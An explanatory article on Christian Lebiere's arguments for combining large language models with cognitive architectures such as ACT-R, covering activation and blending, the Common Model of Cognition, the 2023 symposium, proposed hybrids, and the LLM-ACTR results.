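# Christian Lebiere's arguments for integrating large language models with cognitive architectures

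## Background: Lebiere, ACT-R and language models

Christian Lebiere is on the research faculty in psychology at Carnegie Mellon University and is one of the developers of ACT-R, a cognitive architecture. A cognitive architecture is a computer program that implements a theory of the fixed structures of a mind, such as its memories, its control and its ways of learning. Researchers use it to run models of particular tasks and compare the results with what people do. Lebiere argues that researchers should combine cognitive architectures with large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). He co-organized a 2023 symposium on combining the two.

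In the abstract of his 2024 talk at the Université du Québec à Montréal, *From Large Language Models to Cognitive Architectures*, Lebiere writes that language models store information at scale and answer a wide range of queries. He adds that cognitive architectures explain the mechanisms behind robust human behavior but have often struggled to scale up to real problems.

Lebiere worked on neural networks before cognitive architectures. Lebiere studied computer science at the University of Liège, then took a doctorate in it at Carnegie Mellon and, as UQAM's speaker profile *Christian Lebiere* records, co-developed Cascade-Correlation, a learning algorithm that adds units to a neural network one at a time. Lebiere began working on ACT-R with the psychologist John R. Anderson around 1990, which led to their 1998 book, *The Atomic Components of Thought*. In 1993, the two tried to rebuild ACT-R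 out of standard neural-network parts. Jilk, Lebiere and colleagues (2008), in *SAL*, concede that the result, ACT-RN, was of no practical use. But it led ACT-R's developers to drop symbolic structures that had proved too complex for a network to implement, and to add a way of recalling items that only partly match a request.

### One cycle of ACT-R

ACT-R consists of modules, each of which handles one kind of content: what is in view, hand movements, the current goal, or the facts and experiences stored in declarative memory. The unit of knowledge is the chunk, a small record with labeled slots. Each module exchanges chunks with the rest of the system through buffers, which hold only one chunk at a time. Together, the buffers hold the current situation. A procedural module contains production rules, which pair a condition with an action and can access only the buffers.

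*An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R and its Translation* (Gall and Frühwirth, 2017) illustrates the cycle with the example of a child who has just learned to count and has reached 1.

1. The goal buffer holds a chunk whose current number is 1. The retrieval buffer, where declarative memory deposits its results, holds the fact that 2 follows 1.
2. One rule matches. Its condition is that the goal contains some number X and the retrieved fact gives Y as the successor of X.
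3. The rule fires, which usually takes 50 milliseconds, and no other rule can match in the meantime. Its actions change the number in the goal to Y, here 2, and send declarative memory a request for the fact about the successor of 2.
4. After a delay, declarative memory places the fact that 3 follows 2 in the retrieval buffer. The buffers now describe a new situation, and the same rule matches again.

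Perception and movement work the same way. A rule sends a request to the visual or manual module, and the buffers change when the module has finished. If several rules match at once, ACT-R selects one by its utility, a learned estimate of how useful the rule has been. Modules can run in parallel, but only one rule fires at a time. This bottleneck slows ACT-R down, which its developers consider a strength because people have the same limit. Like people, an ACT-R model takes longer to do a mental addition and a multiplication together than to do either alone.

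### Activation and blending

Often more than one chunk could satisfy a request. Which of them ACT-R recalls, and how quickly, depends on a number attached to each chunk, its activation. The core of it is base-level activation, B, which reflects how recently and how often the system has used the chunk:

B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d)

Each t is the time since one past use, and d is a decay rate, usually 0.5. At that value, each use leaves a trace that fades with the square root of the elapsed time, and the traces add up. The "R" in ACT-R stands for "rational", after the assumption that human memory has adapted to the statistics of its environment. The formula takes a logarithm because, under that assumption, B estimates the log odds that the chunk will be needed now.

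Context, similarity and noise modify this base level. Activation spreads from whatever is in the focus of attention to chunks that experience has associated with it, so a goal about bread makes butter easier to recall. A chunk loses activation for every feature on which it differs from the request. In *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind* (Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues, 2024), the loss on a numerical feature runs from 0 for an exact match to 1 for the greatest possible mismatch. Random noise makes recall probabilistic. The probability of retrieving a chunk with total activation A is e^(A/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all candidate chunks. The lower the temperature τ, the more likely the most active chunk is to be retrieved.

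In a simple example that ignores context and similarity, a model used chunk 1 three times, 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago, and chunk 2 once, 100 seconds ago. With d = 0.5, the uses of chunk 1 contribute 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so B = ln 0.8 = −0.22. For chunk 2, B = ln 0.1 = −2.30. At a temperature of 1, the exponential undoes the logarithm, so the retrieval probabilities are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.1, which gives 0.89 for chunk 1 and 0.11 for chunk 2.

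Suppose chunk 1 records an outcome of 10 and chunk 2 an outcome of 1. Ordinary retrieval returns one whole chunk, so the model would recall 10 about nine times in ten and 1 otherwise. Blending, which Lebiere introduced, returns the average of the two outcomes, weighted by each chunk's probability of retrieval. Here that average is 0.89 × 10 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 9.0, which neither chunk contains.

If neither chunk is used for another 100 seconds, the advantage of recency shrinks and the blended value falls to 8.1. With enough time, it would approach 7.75, the plain average over the four uses. If instead the current situation matches chunk 2 exactly and differs from chunk 1 as much as possible on one numerical feature, chunk 1 loses 1 unit of activation and the blended value drops to 7.7.

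*An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory* explains why ACT-R needed blending. In classic ACT-R, a successful retrieval always returns an accurate copy of the stored memory, but people reconstruct memories when they recall them. They also form general ideas, such as what a bird is, from many similar episodes. Blending gives ACT-R some of this ability to generalize.

Critics have long complained that ACT-R has so many adjustable parameters that a modeler could fit almost anything. Lebiere, Pirolli, Thomson and colleagues (2013), in *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture*, reply that modelers keep to default values the research community has settled on, and that shared modeling styles narrow the choices further. This only partly answers the complaint, because it relies on modelers' restraint as well as on the architecture.

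### Deciding from stored instances

The most important of those shared styles for Lebiere's later work is instance-based learning, in which a model decides by recalling similar past situations and how they turned out. The model stores each experience as a chunk containing the situation, the action and the outcome. In a new situation, it blends the stored outcomes for each available action and takes the action with the best expected result. A strategy emerges as experiences accumulate, so the modeler doesn't need to write one.

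Lebiere and Pirolli's group applied this to a search-and-rescue game built in Minecraft, in which three players have 15 minutes to treat victims in a large building. Critical victims earn more points but take longer to treat, and they die halfway through the game if untreated. A player can treat every victim on sight or treat critical victims first, and neither policy is clearly better. The model's chunks record how many victims of each kind were in the room, which policy the player followed, the points earned and the time taken. For each policy, the model blends the past points and the past times, then divides the points by the time. It picks the policy with the higher rate.

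To predict a particular person's actions, Lebiere and colleagues overwrite the model's latest chunk with what that person did, so that the next prediction draws on the player's own history. The model needs no training data before it can play, but a modeler has to decide which features of a room matter and which actions are available. This is fairly easy in a game with two policies.

The 2013 sensemaking paper compares this procedure with neural networks. The chunks in memory correspond to a network's training examples. A network compiles its examples into connection weights during training, while ACT-R keeps its chunks separate and combines them only at recall.

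### The Newell Test and SAL

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, complained that psychologists explained one experimental result after another and lost sight of the whole mind. In *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition* (2003), Anderson and Lebiere turned Newell's lists of requirements into twelve criteria for judging a theory of cognition. Nine concern what a mind must do:

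- behave flexibly, as an almost arbitrary function of its environment;
- operate in real time;
- behave adaptively, in ways that serve its needs;
- use a vast amount of knowledge;
- cope with error and with the unexpected;
- integrate diverse knowledge;
- use natural language;
- have self-awareness and a sense of self;
- learn from its environment.

The other three criteria require that the system acquire its abilities through development, that it have arisen through evolution, and that a brain be able to realize it. *Poppering the Newell test* (2003), a commentary on the proposal, objected that the list rewards a theory for covering many areas, when a good test would also exclude theories that make false predictions. Anderson and Lebiere regarded the criteria as incomplete, since a system could meet all twelve and still not work the way people do.

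Five years later Lebiere again combined ACT-R with a neural network, this time with a working demonstration. SAL ("Synthesis of ACT-R and Leabra") links ACT-R to Leabra, an architecture that Randall O'Reilly of the University of Colorado built from simulated neurons. In the demonstration, set in the video game *Unreal Tournament*, an operator typed a command such as "find armor". The agent then moved from room to room, looked at and identified each object, and picked up the target when it found it.

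Neither architecture could have done this alone, because ACT-R's visual module could not recognize objects in raw images and no Leabra model had been shown to organize behavior over several minutes. The team made the task easier by giving the agent the locations of objects and waypoints in symbolic form, and people managed the pairing of images with names. So the demonstration showed that the two programs could work together, but not how a mind might come to have symbols, a question that Jilk and colleagues call unanswered in both architectures. They also mention a tighter coupling of the two that reproduced details of the attentional blink, people's tendency to miss a second target that appears shortly after a first.

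SAL matters here mainly for its division of labor, which Lebiere and his co-authors chose long before language models became prominent. It uses neural networks for representation, because they process large amounts of data quickly and degrade gracefully when the input is poor, and symbolic rules for control, because a sequence of explicit steps is easier to manage, inspect and learn. On this account, earlier hybrids had mostly disappointed because their designers used both techniques for both jobs.

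### The Common Model of Cognition

The convergence between ACT-R and Leabra encouraged a search for wider agreement. In 2017 John Laird, Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom published a consensus description of the structure that human-like minds share. They first called it a standard model of the mind; by the time of the 2018 AAAI symposium that followed it up, the name was the Common Model of Cognition. Its modules are:

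- working memory, which holds the current situation and goals;
- procedural long-term memory, which holds knowledge about choosing and carrying out actions;
- declarative long-term memory, which holds facts and experiences;
- perception;
- motor control.

The Common Model's cycle is a more general version of ACT-R's. On each pass, procedural memory tests the contents of working memory and selects a single action, which changes working memory or starts a retrieval, a movement or a shift of perception. Both long-term memories, procedural and declarative, learn automatically and incrementally. In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, a plan to add reasoning about one's own cognition, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) stress that the model specifies functions and leaves mechanisms open. For example, it requires symbols to carry numerical information such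 as recency but does not prescribe ACT-R's activation equation.

In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord dispute the claim that the model reflects a consensus. They argue that it has a glaring omission and question the standard of evidence for convergence. The second point has some force, since the three researchers who proposed the model come from the teams behind the architectures said to converge.

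### What a language model is

Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird (2022) wrote that AI programs that produce fluent text could give "the false impression of a mind at work" but were specialized systems that needed massive training. Such programs still need massive training, but the description of them as specialized is out of date. A single model of late 2026 can program, prove theorems and converse, and Lebiere's 2024 abstract already describes language models as answering queries in "robust and general ways".

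The massive training is mostly pre-training. Developers run huge quantities of text through a neural network, and after each prediction they adjust its weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, so that the token which actually came next becomes more probable. A further stage, fine-tuning, adjusts the weights again on a smaller body of material, often human judgments of the model's answers. (Psychologists fine-tuned a language model on people's choices in experiments to make Centaur, whose standing as a theory of the mind is in dispute.)

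After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The model computes its output from those weights and the text in its context window, the limited number of tokens it can process at once. It assigns a probability to every possible next token with the same formula, including the temperature parameter, that ACT-R uses to retrieve chunks. A fact that a user mentions can affect the model's answers while it remains in the window, but it does not change the weights. To use the fact in a later conversation, developers have to store it outside the network and insert it into the window again.

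ACT-R does not separate training from use in this way. When the model in the worked example recalls chunk 1, that recall counts as a fourth use and raises the chunk's activation for the next request.

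## Lebiere's case: what language models lack and what architectures supply

In the abstract of his June 2024 Montreal talk, which UQAM published, Lebiere contrasts the breadth of language models with the explanatory strength of architectures. He also criticizes how language models acquire their abilities. He writes that they are "not truly generative" because they depend on massive amounts of external data for pre-training, and then on smaller but still significant amounts of human feedback.

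Lebiere uses "generative" in an unusual way. The word normally describes a model that produces new text or images, as language models do, but he objects that they don't generate the knowledge behind the text. An instance-based model in ACT-R generates some of its knowledge by learning from its own experience. However, ACT-R models usually also start from rules and facts that a modeler wrote, so they depend on outside knowledge too. The objection also fits language models less well than it did in 2024, because their training now includes their own attempts at problems with checkable answers.

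Lebiere claims that language models and cognitive architectures share "a surprising number of common assumptions" about human-like intelligence, which make a deep integration possible. He does not list the assumptions in the abstract. The formula both use to turn scores into probabilities is weak evidence of a shared view of intelligence, since physicists also use it for systems unrelated to minds. A better candidate is the idea that a system's knowledge should reflect the statistics of its environment. ACT-R's activation equation is based on that idea, and pre-training fits a language model to the statistics of text.

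Lebiere has since returned to the theme. MathPsych / ICCM's *ACT-R Workshop* (2025) lists him as the opening speaker of a session on hybrid theories at a July 29, 2025 meeting on the long-term future of cognitive architectures. His talk was titled "Integrating cognitive architectures and generative models" (Lebiere, 2025, in *Session 3*). He made a broader claim in a June 2026 talk at UQAM, *Knowledge and reasoning across the bands of cognition* (2026), that neuro-symbolic architectures combine the learning and generalization of neural networks with symbolic representation and inference. The abstract of that talk does not mention language models.

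In a talk at UQAM on the same day, *Why we need Cognitive Architectures such as ACT-R for Cognitive Principles* (2026), Nele Russwinkel, who also works with ACT-R, argued more directly against relying on language models alone. Russwinkel granted that generative AI has made interaction with machines much more fluent, but argued that it remains insufficient in changing real-world environments, where long-term interaction also requires structured representations and a way to adapt one's control of the situation. The abstract cites only studies of people and cognitive models, which can't show how a current language model would perform.

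### The 2023 symposium

The most detailed list of what each side lacks comes from "Integrating Cognitive Architectures and Generative Models", a symposium that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence hosted in Arlington, Virginia, on October 25–27, 2023. Lebiere organized it with Laird, Rosenbloom, David Reitter of Google DeepMind and Andrea Stocco, a psychologist at the University of Washington. About 60 people attended, in person or online, most from the cognitive architecture community and fewer from deep learning. The five organizers wrote the account of it in the joint report by Colter, Laird and colleagues on that autumn's symposia, so the list is largely the cognitive architecture community's view of deep learning technology.

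Speakers presented four strategies for integration, from querying a language model as an outside source of knowledge to rebuilding an architecture out of neural networks. In the discussions, participants valued language models above all for their capacity to absorb and retrieve information from vast bodies of text. They also found many limits. Language models, as they stood in late 2023:

- made up facts;
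- had no persistent memory beyond the context window;
- could not learn incrementally;
- could not reason through their output and revise it;
- lacked metacognition, the ability to reason about their own cognition;
- took massive resources to train;
- lacked grounding, a connection between words and the things they stand for.

The organizers say that the advantages of architectures complement these limits but do not pair each limit with a remedy. Some pairings of limit and remedy are much more convincing than others.

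### Memory and incremental learning

The best match is on memory, since ACT-R keeps learning as it is used and a language model's weights normally stay fixed.

Laird, Wray and colleagues made the fullest version of this argument at the symposium in *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration*, which Lebiere did not co-write. (A transformer is the kind of neural network that most language models use.) They discuss two ways language models are said to learn after pre-training. One is "in-context learning", in which a model adapts to the examples or instructions in its prompt. Laird, Wray and colleagues find it odd to call this learning, since it doesn't change the model's weights. A household robot that learned this way would need its owner to explain where the cups go at the start of every session. The other is fine-tuning, which lasts but happens offline, and repeated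 rounds of it can destroy what the network learned for earlier tasks.

They also concede that a language model can get a lasting memory without an architecture like ACT-R. Their example is Generative Agents, a 2023 system by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in which language models play characters in a small simulated town. The program saves each character's experiences as text and inserts the relevant ones into later prompts, so the characters' behavior changes over time without any change to the model's weights.

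*Psychologically-Valid Generative Agents*, a symposium paper that Lebiere co-wrote with Mitsopoulos, Bose and others, describes a clear similarity between this procedure and instance-based learning in ACT-R. Both store experiences individually and weight them by relevance when recalling them. The similarity supports Lebiere's claim that the two traditions share assumptions, but it also makes ACT-R look less necessary, since Park's team built such a memory without it.

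ACT-R still offers a recall equation that psychologists have tested against human memory. This matters to Mitsopoulos and colleagues because they want to simulate people, whereas someone who only wants a useful assistant has less reason to care whether its memory fades at a human rate. They criticize a different set of simulated agents, whose decisions came entirely from a language model, for having no explicit mechanism to represent human processes such as recall by recency and frequency. They add that language models "lack cognitive competence" in ways that sometimes lead to fragile or bizarre behavior, citing studies of the models available in 2023.

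Incremental learning is also a difficulty for hybrids, because attaching a network to an architecture that learns from every experience doesn't make the network learn that way. Laird, Wray and colleagues want the network to do so too, because they admit that existing architectures' learning mechanisms can't yet acquire the flexible, context-sensitive predictive knowledge that transformers are good at learning. They propose training a transformer on an agent's experiences as they happen, but they say it is an open question whether this training would converge on anything useful or would overwrite earlier knowledge. It is also unclear whether one agent would have enough experience, since language models improve with more data and see the same data repeatedly in training.

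Their fallback is a robot that works eight hours a day with a fixed network. While idle, it replays the day's experiences and fine-tunes the network on them, roughly as people consolidate memories in sleep. This would update the network every night, but during the day any lasting learning would still take place in the architecture's own memories.

### Invented facts and unrevised answers

A record of individual experiences also helps keep an agent from making up past events. Laird, Wray and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes commitments to others. Episodic memory, a store of particular past events, lets the agent recall exactly what it promised. A transformer trained on the same experiences could predict the type of promise the agent would make in the present situation, but an agent that relied only on such predictions might report a plausible promise that it never made.

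However, the remedy covers only what the agent has experienced, and many invented facts concern the rest of the world. *Metacognitive AI* (Wei, Shakarian and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that Lebiere co-signed, cites a language model that falsely accused a professor of sexual harassment and had no way to check its facts. The paper treats this and other failures as a sign that pure engineering is unlikely to be enough and that AI needs metacognition. But the persistence of failures in 2023, even after heavy investment, is weak evidence that further engineering wouldn't fix them.

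When the symposium's organizers asked participants to design integrated systems, a common proposal was to have a cognitive architecture check the language model's output for errors. To catch the false accusation, the architecture would have needed reliable information about the professor, or a rule for finding some. Architectures have struggled to scale up to this sort of broad knowledge, and Colter and colleagues do not explain where it would come from, so they have not shown that an architecture would correct this fault.

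ACT-R's own memory would also be poorly suited to checking facts. Partial matching can retrieve the wrong chunk, and blending can produce a value that no chunk contains. These properties are useful in a theory of human memory because people make such mistakes.

On revision, the organizers contrast the open-ended cycles of architectures with language models, which they call "one-pass systems". ACT-R's cycle allows revision because each rule responds to what the last one changed, but the counting model would never check its work unless a modeler wrote a rule for checking or the model somehow learned one. This is the most outdated complaint on the list, because current language models can work through a problem at length before they answer and correct mistakes on the way.

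### Training costs and grounding

Colter and colleagues point out that people can give an architecture knowledge directly, without extensive offline training. This is true of the search-and-rescue model, though it required the modeler's labor.

The value of this advantage in a hybrid is less clear. Adding ACT-R to a language model doesn't reduce the training the language model needs. It could reduce the training needed for each new task after that, if the architecture learns the task from a few examples while the language model supplies general knowledge. Thomson and Bastian (2024), in *Integrating Cognitive Architectures with Foundation Models*, recommend this division of labor because they consider human-like learning from few examples to be the main strength of architectures.

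The organizers offer no remedy for the lack of grounding, and they say that symbolic systems have the same problem. A symbol in a program gets its connection to the world from the people who interpret it. A language model replaces the symbol with a list of numbers, but the organizers think this only moves the problem into a different format.

Laird, Wray and colleagues are more hopeful. They want an agent's knowledge to come from its own perception and action, whereas a language model's comes from text and perhaps collections of images. Park's simulated characters avoid this problem only because everything in their world reaches them as language. Cognitive architectures have modules for perception and movement, but in SAL, ACT-R had to rely on a neural network to recognize objects, so other neural networks would have to do much of the hard part of grounding.

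### Adding metacognition to the Common Model

The organizers say that language models lack metacognition, and say only that architectures "may" include it. The claim about language models now needs qualifying. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, conclude that people and language models can sometimes look quite alike in their metacognition, although many differences remain.

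The second half was an open problem for Lebiere and his colleagues as well. In *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024), he and five co-authors sketched a separate module for "metacognitive assessment", which would observe the other modules and register things like surprise and familiarity. They were not sure that it should be a module. They sent the proposal twice to the participants of an earlier workshop on emotion without getting a consensus, and they put off the general question of metacognition.

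In June 2025 Laird, Lebiere, Rosenbloom and Stocco defined metacognition as reasoning over explicit representations, in working memory, of an agent's own abilities and processes. Some architectures, such as Clarion and MIDCA, add special modules to monitor and modify ordinary cognition. The four researchers prefer to use the same modules and the same cycle for both metacognition and ordinary cognition, so that an agent reasons about its own memory in the same way it reasons about chess.

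The architectures also do not let an agent inspect its long-term memories directly, so it can reason only about what reaches working memory. This limit rules out complete self-knowledge, but the researchers consider it more efficient and closer to how the brain's memory works.

The proposal makes three additions to the Common Model:

- Process-state buffers in working memory carry information about what each module is doing: whether a request succeeded, how certain the result is, or whether an answer seems to be there but won't come.
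- Episodic memory becomes distinct from semantic memory, which holds general facts. It lets the agent reconstruct a past sequence of its own reasoning.
- Working memory can hold hypothetical past or future states with a mark that sets them apart from the present. The agent can apply its ordinary knowledge to an imagined situation without mistaking it for the real one.

One of their examples is an agent playing Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word. The agent has some of the letters and searches semantic memory for a word that fits.

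1. Initiation: semantic memory returns "tripe", and its process-state buffer indicates that the word is uncommon. The agent now has a piece of information about its own memory, which it can follow up or ignore.
2. Reasoning: the agent asks episodic memory for an occasion on which "tripe" was a Wordle answer. No particular occasion comes back, perhaps because hundreds of past games interfere with one another, but the buffer indicates that the word is very familiar. The agent reasons that it would hardly have met so uncommon a word anywhere else, so "tripe" was probably the answer to an earlier puzzle.
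3. Termination: the agent drops "tripe", on the assumption that answers don't repeat, and goes back to looking for a word.

The failed retrieval is still useful to the agent because it came with a signal about how familiar the word was. To reach its conclusion, the agent must also know that a rare but familiar word is likely to be an old answer, which it must have learned or received from a modeler. Laird and colleagues say they do not specify in detail the large body of such knowledge that human-like metacognition would require.

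Another example shows the purpose of the other two additions. A one-armed robot putting leftovers in a refrigerator opens and closes the door for every item. When its instructor says it needs to do better, the robot recalls its actions from episodic memory and notices that it keeps returning to the same situation. It then imagines standing at the open door with items still on the counter, suppresses the action of closing the door, and learns to suppress it in future.

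### What ACT-R lacks

Laird and colleagues compare their proposal with three existing architectures: ACT-R, Rosenbloom's Sigma and Laird's Soar. ACT-R has the least of what the proposal calls for.

| Part of the proposal | ACT-R | Sigma | Soar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-state information in the existing module buffers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Process-state information about procedural memory | No | Yes | Yes |
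| Something like a buffer for how desirable a situation is | No | Yes | No |
| Architectural mechanism for hypothetical states | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separate episodic memory | No | No | Yes |

ACT-R could come close to reproducing the Wordle example, since its memory buffer can hold information about how a retrieval went. But it would have to send both requests to its single declarative memory, which performs only some of the functions of an episodic memory.

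The gap in procedural memory matters more. Suppose a chess player has run out of memorized opening moves and no single move stands out. At this impasse, Soar and Sigma automatically create a substate, a separate workspace that records why the agent is stuck and where it can try moves on copies of the board. ACT-R has no equivalent, so a modeler has to foresee the impasse and write rules for it.

ACT-R models can still plan, but they keep imagined situations apart from real ones by convention. The modeler reserves certain slots in a chunk to mark it as hypothetical, and the architecture does not enforce the distinction. If a rule doesn't check those slots, the model may treat a plan as a fact. Laird and colleagues call this confusion hallucination, the same word the symposium's organizers used for facts that language models invent.

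ACT-R therefore supplies only part of the metacognition that integration is supposed to provide, and Soar would be the better partner for this purpose. The proposal also does not discuss how either architecture would monitor a language model. If a language model served as one of the agent's memories, its process-state buffer would have to indicate how far to trust each answer. That signal would have to come from the language model or from a separate check on it. If it came from the language model, the architecture's judgment could be no better than the model's ability to assess its own knowledge, which the symposium's participants found missing.

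## Proposed hybrids, and the case that they are easier to interpret and trust

How well an architecture could monitor a language model depends on how the two are connected. Colter and colleagues sort the designs from the 2023 symposium into four strategies: offline integration, modular integration, system-level integration and unification.

### The four strategies

In offline integration, the two programs stay separate and one supplies the other with material. The architecture may query the language model for knowledge, or it may produce behavior that is used to train a network. Kirk, Wray and Laird (2023), in *Exploiting Language Models as a Source of Knowledge for Cognitive Agents*, query language models for knowledge about how to do tasks. Zhu and Simmons (2024), in *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model*, used a language model's general knowledge to set up a cognitive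 agent for kitchen tasks. It worked more efficiently than an agent that relied on a language model for everything. Once the knowledge is in the architecture, people can read and correct it, which is much harder to do with a network's weights.

Modular integration puts a language model inside an existing architecture, usually as a long-term memory that the architecture can read but not change. The transformer that Laird, Wray and colleagues propose for Soar would also be a long-term memory, but it would keep learning. It would predict the next changes to Soar's working memory, a graph of symbols for the current situation, goals and plans, taking the current graph as input. Soar would place each prediction in a separate buffer so that its rules could distinguish a prediction from a perception or a recalled event. The graph format is a major obstacle because transformers process a sequence of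 tokens, while many parts of the graph can change at once.

System-level integration uses several generative models for different functions. *Cognitive LLMs* (Wu, Oltramari and colleagues, 2025) cites Ron Sun's plan to use language models in the Clarion architecture's modules for perception, memory, motor control and communication. When more of the modules are neural networks, the architecture's own rules can explain less of the agent's behavior.

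Unification rebuilds the architecture itself out of neural networks. Ororbia and Kelly (2023), in *A Neuro-mimetic Realization of the Common Model of Cognition*, do this with a system called CogNGen. Its memory stores patterns as lists of numbers. Given a cue, it compares the cue with every stored pattern and returns a weighted sum:

result = sum over all patterns of (similarity to the cue)^b × pattern

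With b = 1, the result becomes muddled as patterns accumulate. Ororbia and Kelly set b to 100, so the closest pattern dominates. A pattern 1.5 times as similar to the cue as another gets 1.5^100 times the weight, or about 4 × 10^17. In later versions, they plan to use exponential weights, as ACT-R does for retrieval. They point out that a transformer's attention layers already use this formula to weight the tokens in the context by relevance.

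Blending in ACT-R and attention in transformers both return an average of stored items with exponential weights, which makes Lebiere's claim about shared assumptions more concrete. But ACT-R computes the weights from recency, frequency and similarity, while a transformer learns in training what counts as relevant.

CogNGen also avoids back-propagation, the usual way of training neural networks, partly because networks trained that way on a series of tasks forget the earlier ones. But it contains no language model, and Ororbia and Kelly discuss only preliminary results on learning mazes.

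### An architecture that inspects the output

The symposium's breakout groups favored a design in which a language model produces quick, intuitive answers, which psychologists call System 1 thinking, and an architecture above it provides the slow, deliberate control of System 2. The architecture checks for errors, reasons about the request, adds context and maintains memories. *Synergistic Integration of Large Language Models and Cognitive Architectures for Robust AI* (Romero, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) describes control at an earlier point, where symbolic representations guide the prompts that the language model receives.

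*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) applies the inspecting layout to a robot controlled by Soar. The language model translates a person's instructions into symbols, supplies common-sense knowledge and turns symbols back into language. The Soar agent checks the model's answers against its own knowledge of the current situation. For example, it could reject a suggestion to put a cup in the dishwasher if its knowledge included the fact that the kitchen had no dishwasher.

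This check works because the agent has its own evidence about the kitchen, but it has no such evidence for most general knowledge. ACT-R would also need help with logical reasoning. *Enabling High-Level Machine Reasoning with Cognitive Neuro-Symbolic Systems* (2023) describes its production rules as poorly suited to the task and adds a separate inference engine.

### Psychologically-Valid Generative Agents

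The design that Lebiere co-wrote for the symposium has a different purpose, which is to simulate how a population behaves. Mitsopoulos and colleagues combine instance-based learning in ACT-R with a language model that gives each agent a voice, as in Park's simulated town. An agent deciding whether to wear a mask during an epidemic would go through these steps:

1. **Beliefs.** A stance detector, a program that extracts attitudes from text, processes social media posts. It records each belief, how strongly the writer holds it and whether the writer's sentiment toward it is positive or negative.
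2. **Chunks.** Positive and negative attitudes become competing chunks in ACT-R's memory. The strength of a belief sets the chunk's activation, and the ratio of positive to negative attitudes sets the chunks' relative frequency. If three-quarters of the attitudes favor masks and nothing else differs, ACT-R retrieves the favorable chunk 75% of the time at a temperature of 1. The language model uses the same beliefs to write a profile of the agent.
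3. **Situation.** The agent receives the total number of cases and the number of sick people among its contacts.
4. **Decision.** ACT-R compares this situation with past ones and blends their outcomes to estimate the value of wearing a mask and of going without. The agent's attitudes and its experience both affect the choice.
5. **Conversation.** The language model uses the profile, the agent's memories and recent events to write what the agent says to others in its network. They treat the conversation as an observation, which can change their own beliefs and later decisions.

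In this version ACT-R makes the decision, so a researcher can trace it to particular chunks. But Mitsopoulos and colleagues also suggest that the language model could supply chunks, their activations and the similarities between them. If it supplied any of these, part of the explanation for a decision would lie inside the language model, which ACT-R's trace doesn't cover.

They report two kinds of test, both of the ACT-R component without a language model. In one, agents forecast the share of a US state's population that wore masks each day over the first three waves of COVID-19. The agents also reproduced a pattern in the real data, where mask-wearing lagged the transmission rate by a week and rose over the three waves. The paper does not compare the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as assuming that tomorrow's share will equal today's, which is hard to beat when a quantity changes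 slowly.

The other test placed agents in a network modeled on the population of Portland, with about 10,000 people who had 11 contacts each on average. Every seven days during the 105-day simulation, the agents learned how many of their contacts were infected, and they tended to wear a mask if more than three were. Masks lowered the peak of the epidemic, and well-connected agents wore them most when transmission was high.

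The masking rule, which Mitsopoulos and colleagues call arbitrary, largely determines who wears a mask. An agent with three contacts can never have more than three infected contacts. The test therefore shows that the agents can run in a large network, but it is not evidence that people behave this way. The full combination with a language model remained a proposal.

### LLM-ACTR, a tested hybrid

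Wu and colleagues, working without Lebiere, did test combining ACT-R with a language model. Their system, LLM-ACTR, uses the second kind of offline integration, in which a network trains on behavior produced by an architecture.

In the task, a production-line manager must choose which of two stages to shorten so that defects increase least. In the example that Wu and colleagues give, the manager has to save 4 seconds. Pre-assembly takes 40 seconds and runs at 88% effectiveness, while assembly takes 44 seconds and runs at 80.1%. An ACT-R model with 18 production rules learns the task from rewards and penalties, and moves from a novice's strategy to an expert's over 15 or 16 trials. It produced 2,012 decisions. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, an open language model with 13 billion parameters, to predict the ACT-R model's choices, and tested it on problems they had left out of the training.

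| System | Agreement with the ACT-R model | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-ACTR | 65.8% | 0.653 |
| Random guessing | 48.3% | 0.693 |
| Llama 2 without fine-tuning | 35.6% | 1.133 |

The improvement over plain Llama looks large because the baseline is oddly low. With only two options, reversing plain Llama's answers would raise its agreement from 36% to 64%. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of the unmodified Llama also reached 64%, so fine-tuning added little. The second measure, negative log-likelihood, penalizes a system for giving a low probability to the choice that was made. LLM-ACTR's score is equivalent to giving that choice a probability of 52% each time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

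The simple classifier's accuracy fell to 42% when it had to predict the ACT-R model's strategy as well as its choice. In 2024, Wu and colleagues found no significant improvement when they added the ACT-R model's full reasoning traces to the classifier's input. In the 2025 version, they inserted a summary of the traces into a smaller Llama model during fine-tuning and got a slightly better fit, but they describe the effect as limited.

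An anonymous reviewer for the journal Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence rated the paper weak. The reviewer found it wordy, noted that it overlooked earlier hybrids built on Soar and Clarion, and asked whether the fine-tuned model had any advantage over the original ACT-R model. Wu and colleagues replied that ACT-R was not a suitable baseline because it was the teacher in their design. They shortened the paper and added references. A second reviewer had recommended acceptance, and the journal accepted the revision.

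The reviewer's question still matters, because the tests measure how well LLM-ACTR imitates the ACT-R model, not how well it agrees with people. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the ACT-R model itself needs more detailed human data. LLM-ACTR can take a question in ordinary language, which the ACT-R model can't. But the ACT-R model logs every rule that fires, while fine-tuning turns its decisions into changes in a network's weights, so LLM-ACTR is harder to interpret.

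### Cognitive salience

Lebiere and his colleagues have a more direct method for explaining decisions, called cognitive salience. It measures how much a blended value changes when one feature of the situation changes slightly. Mathematically, it is the derivative of the blended value with respect to that feature.

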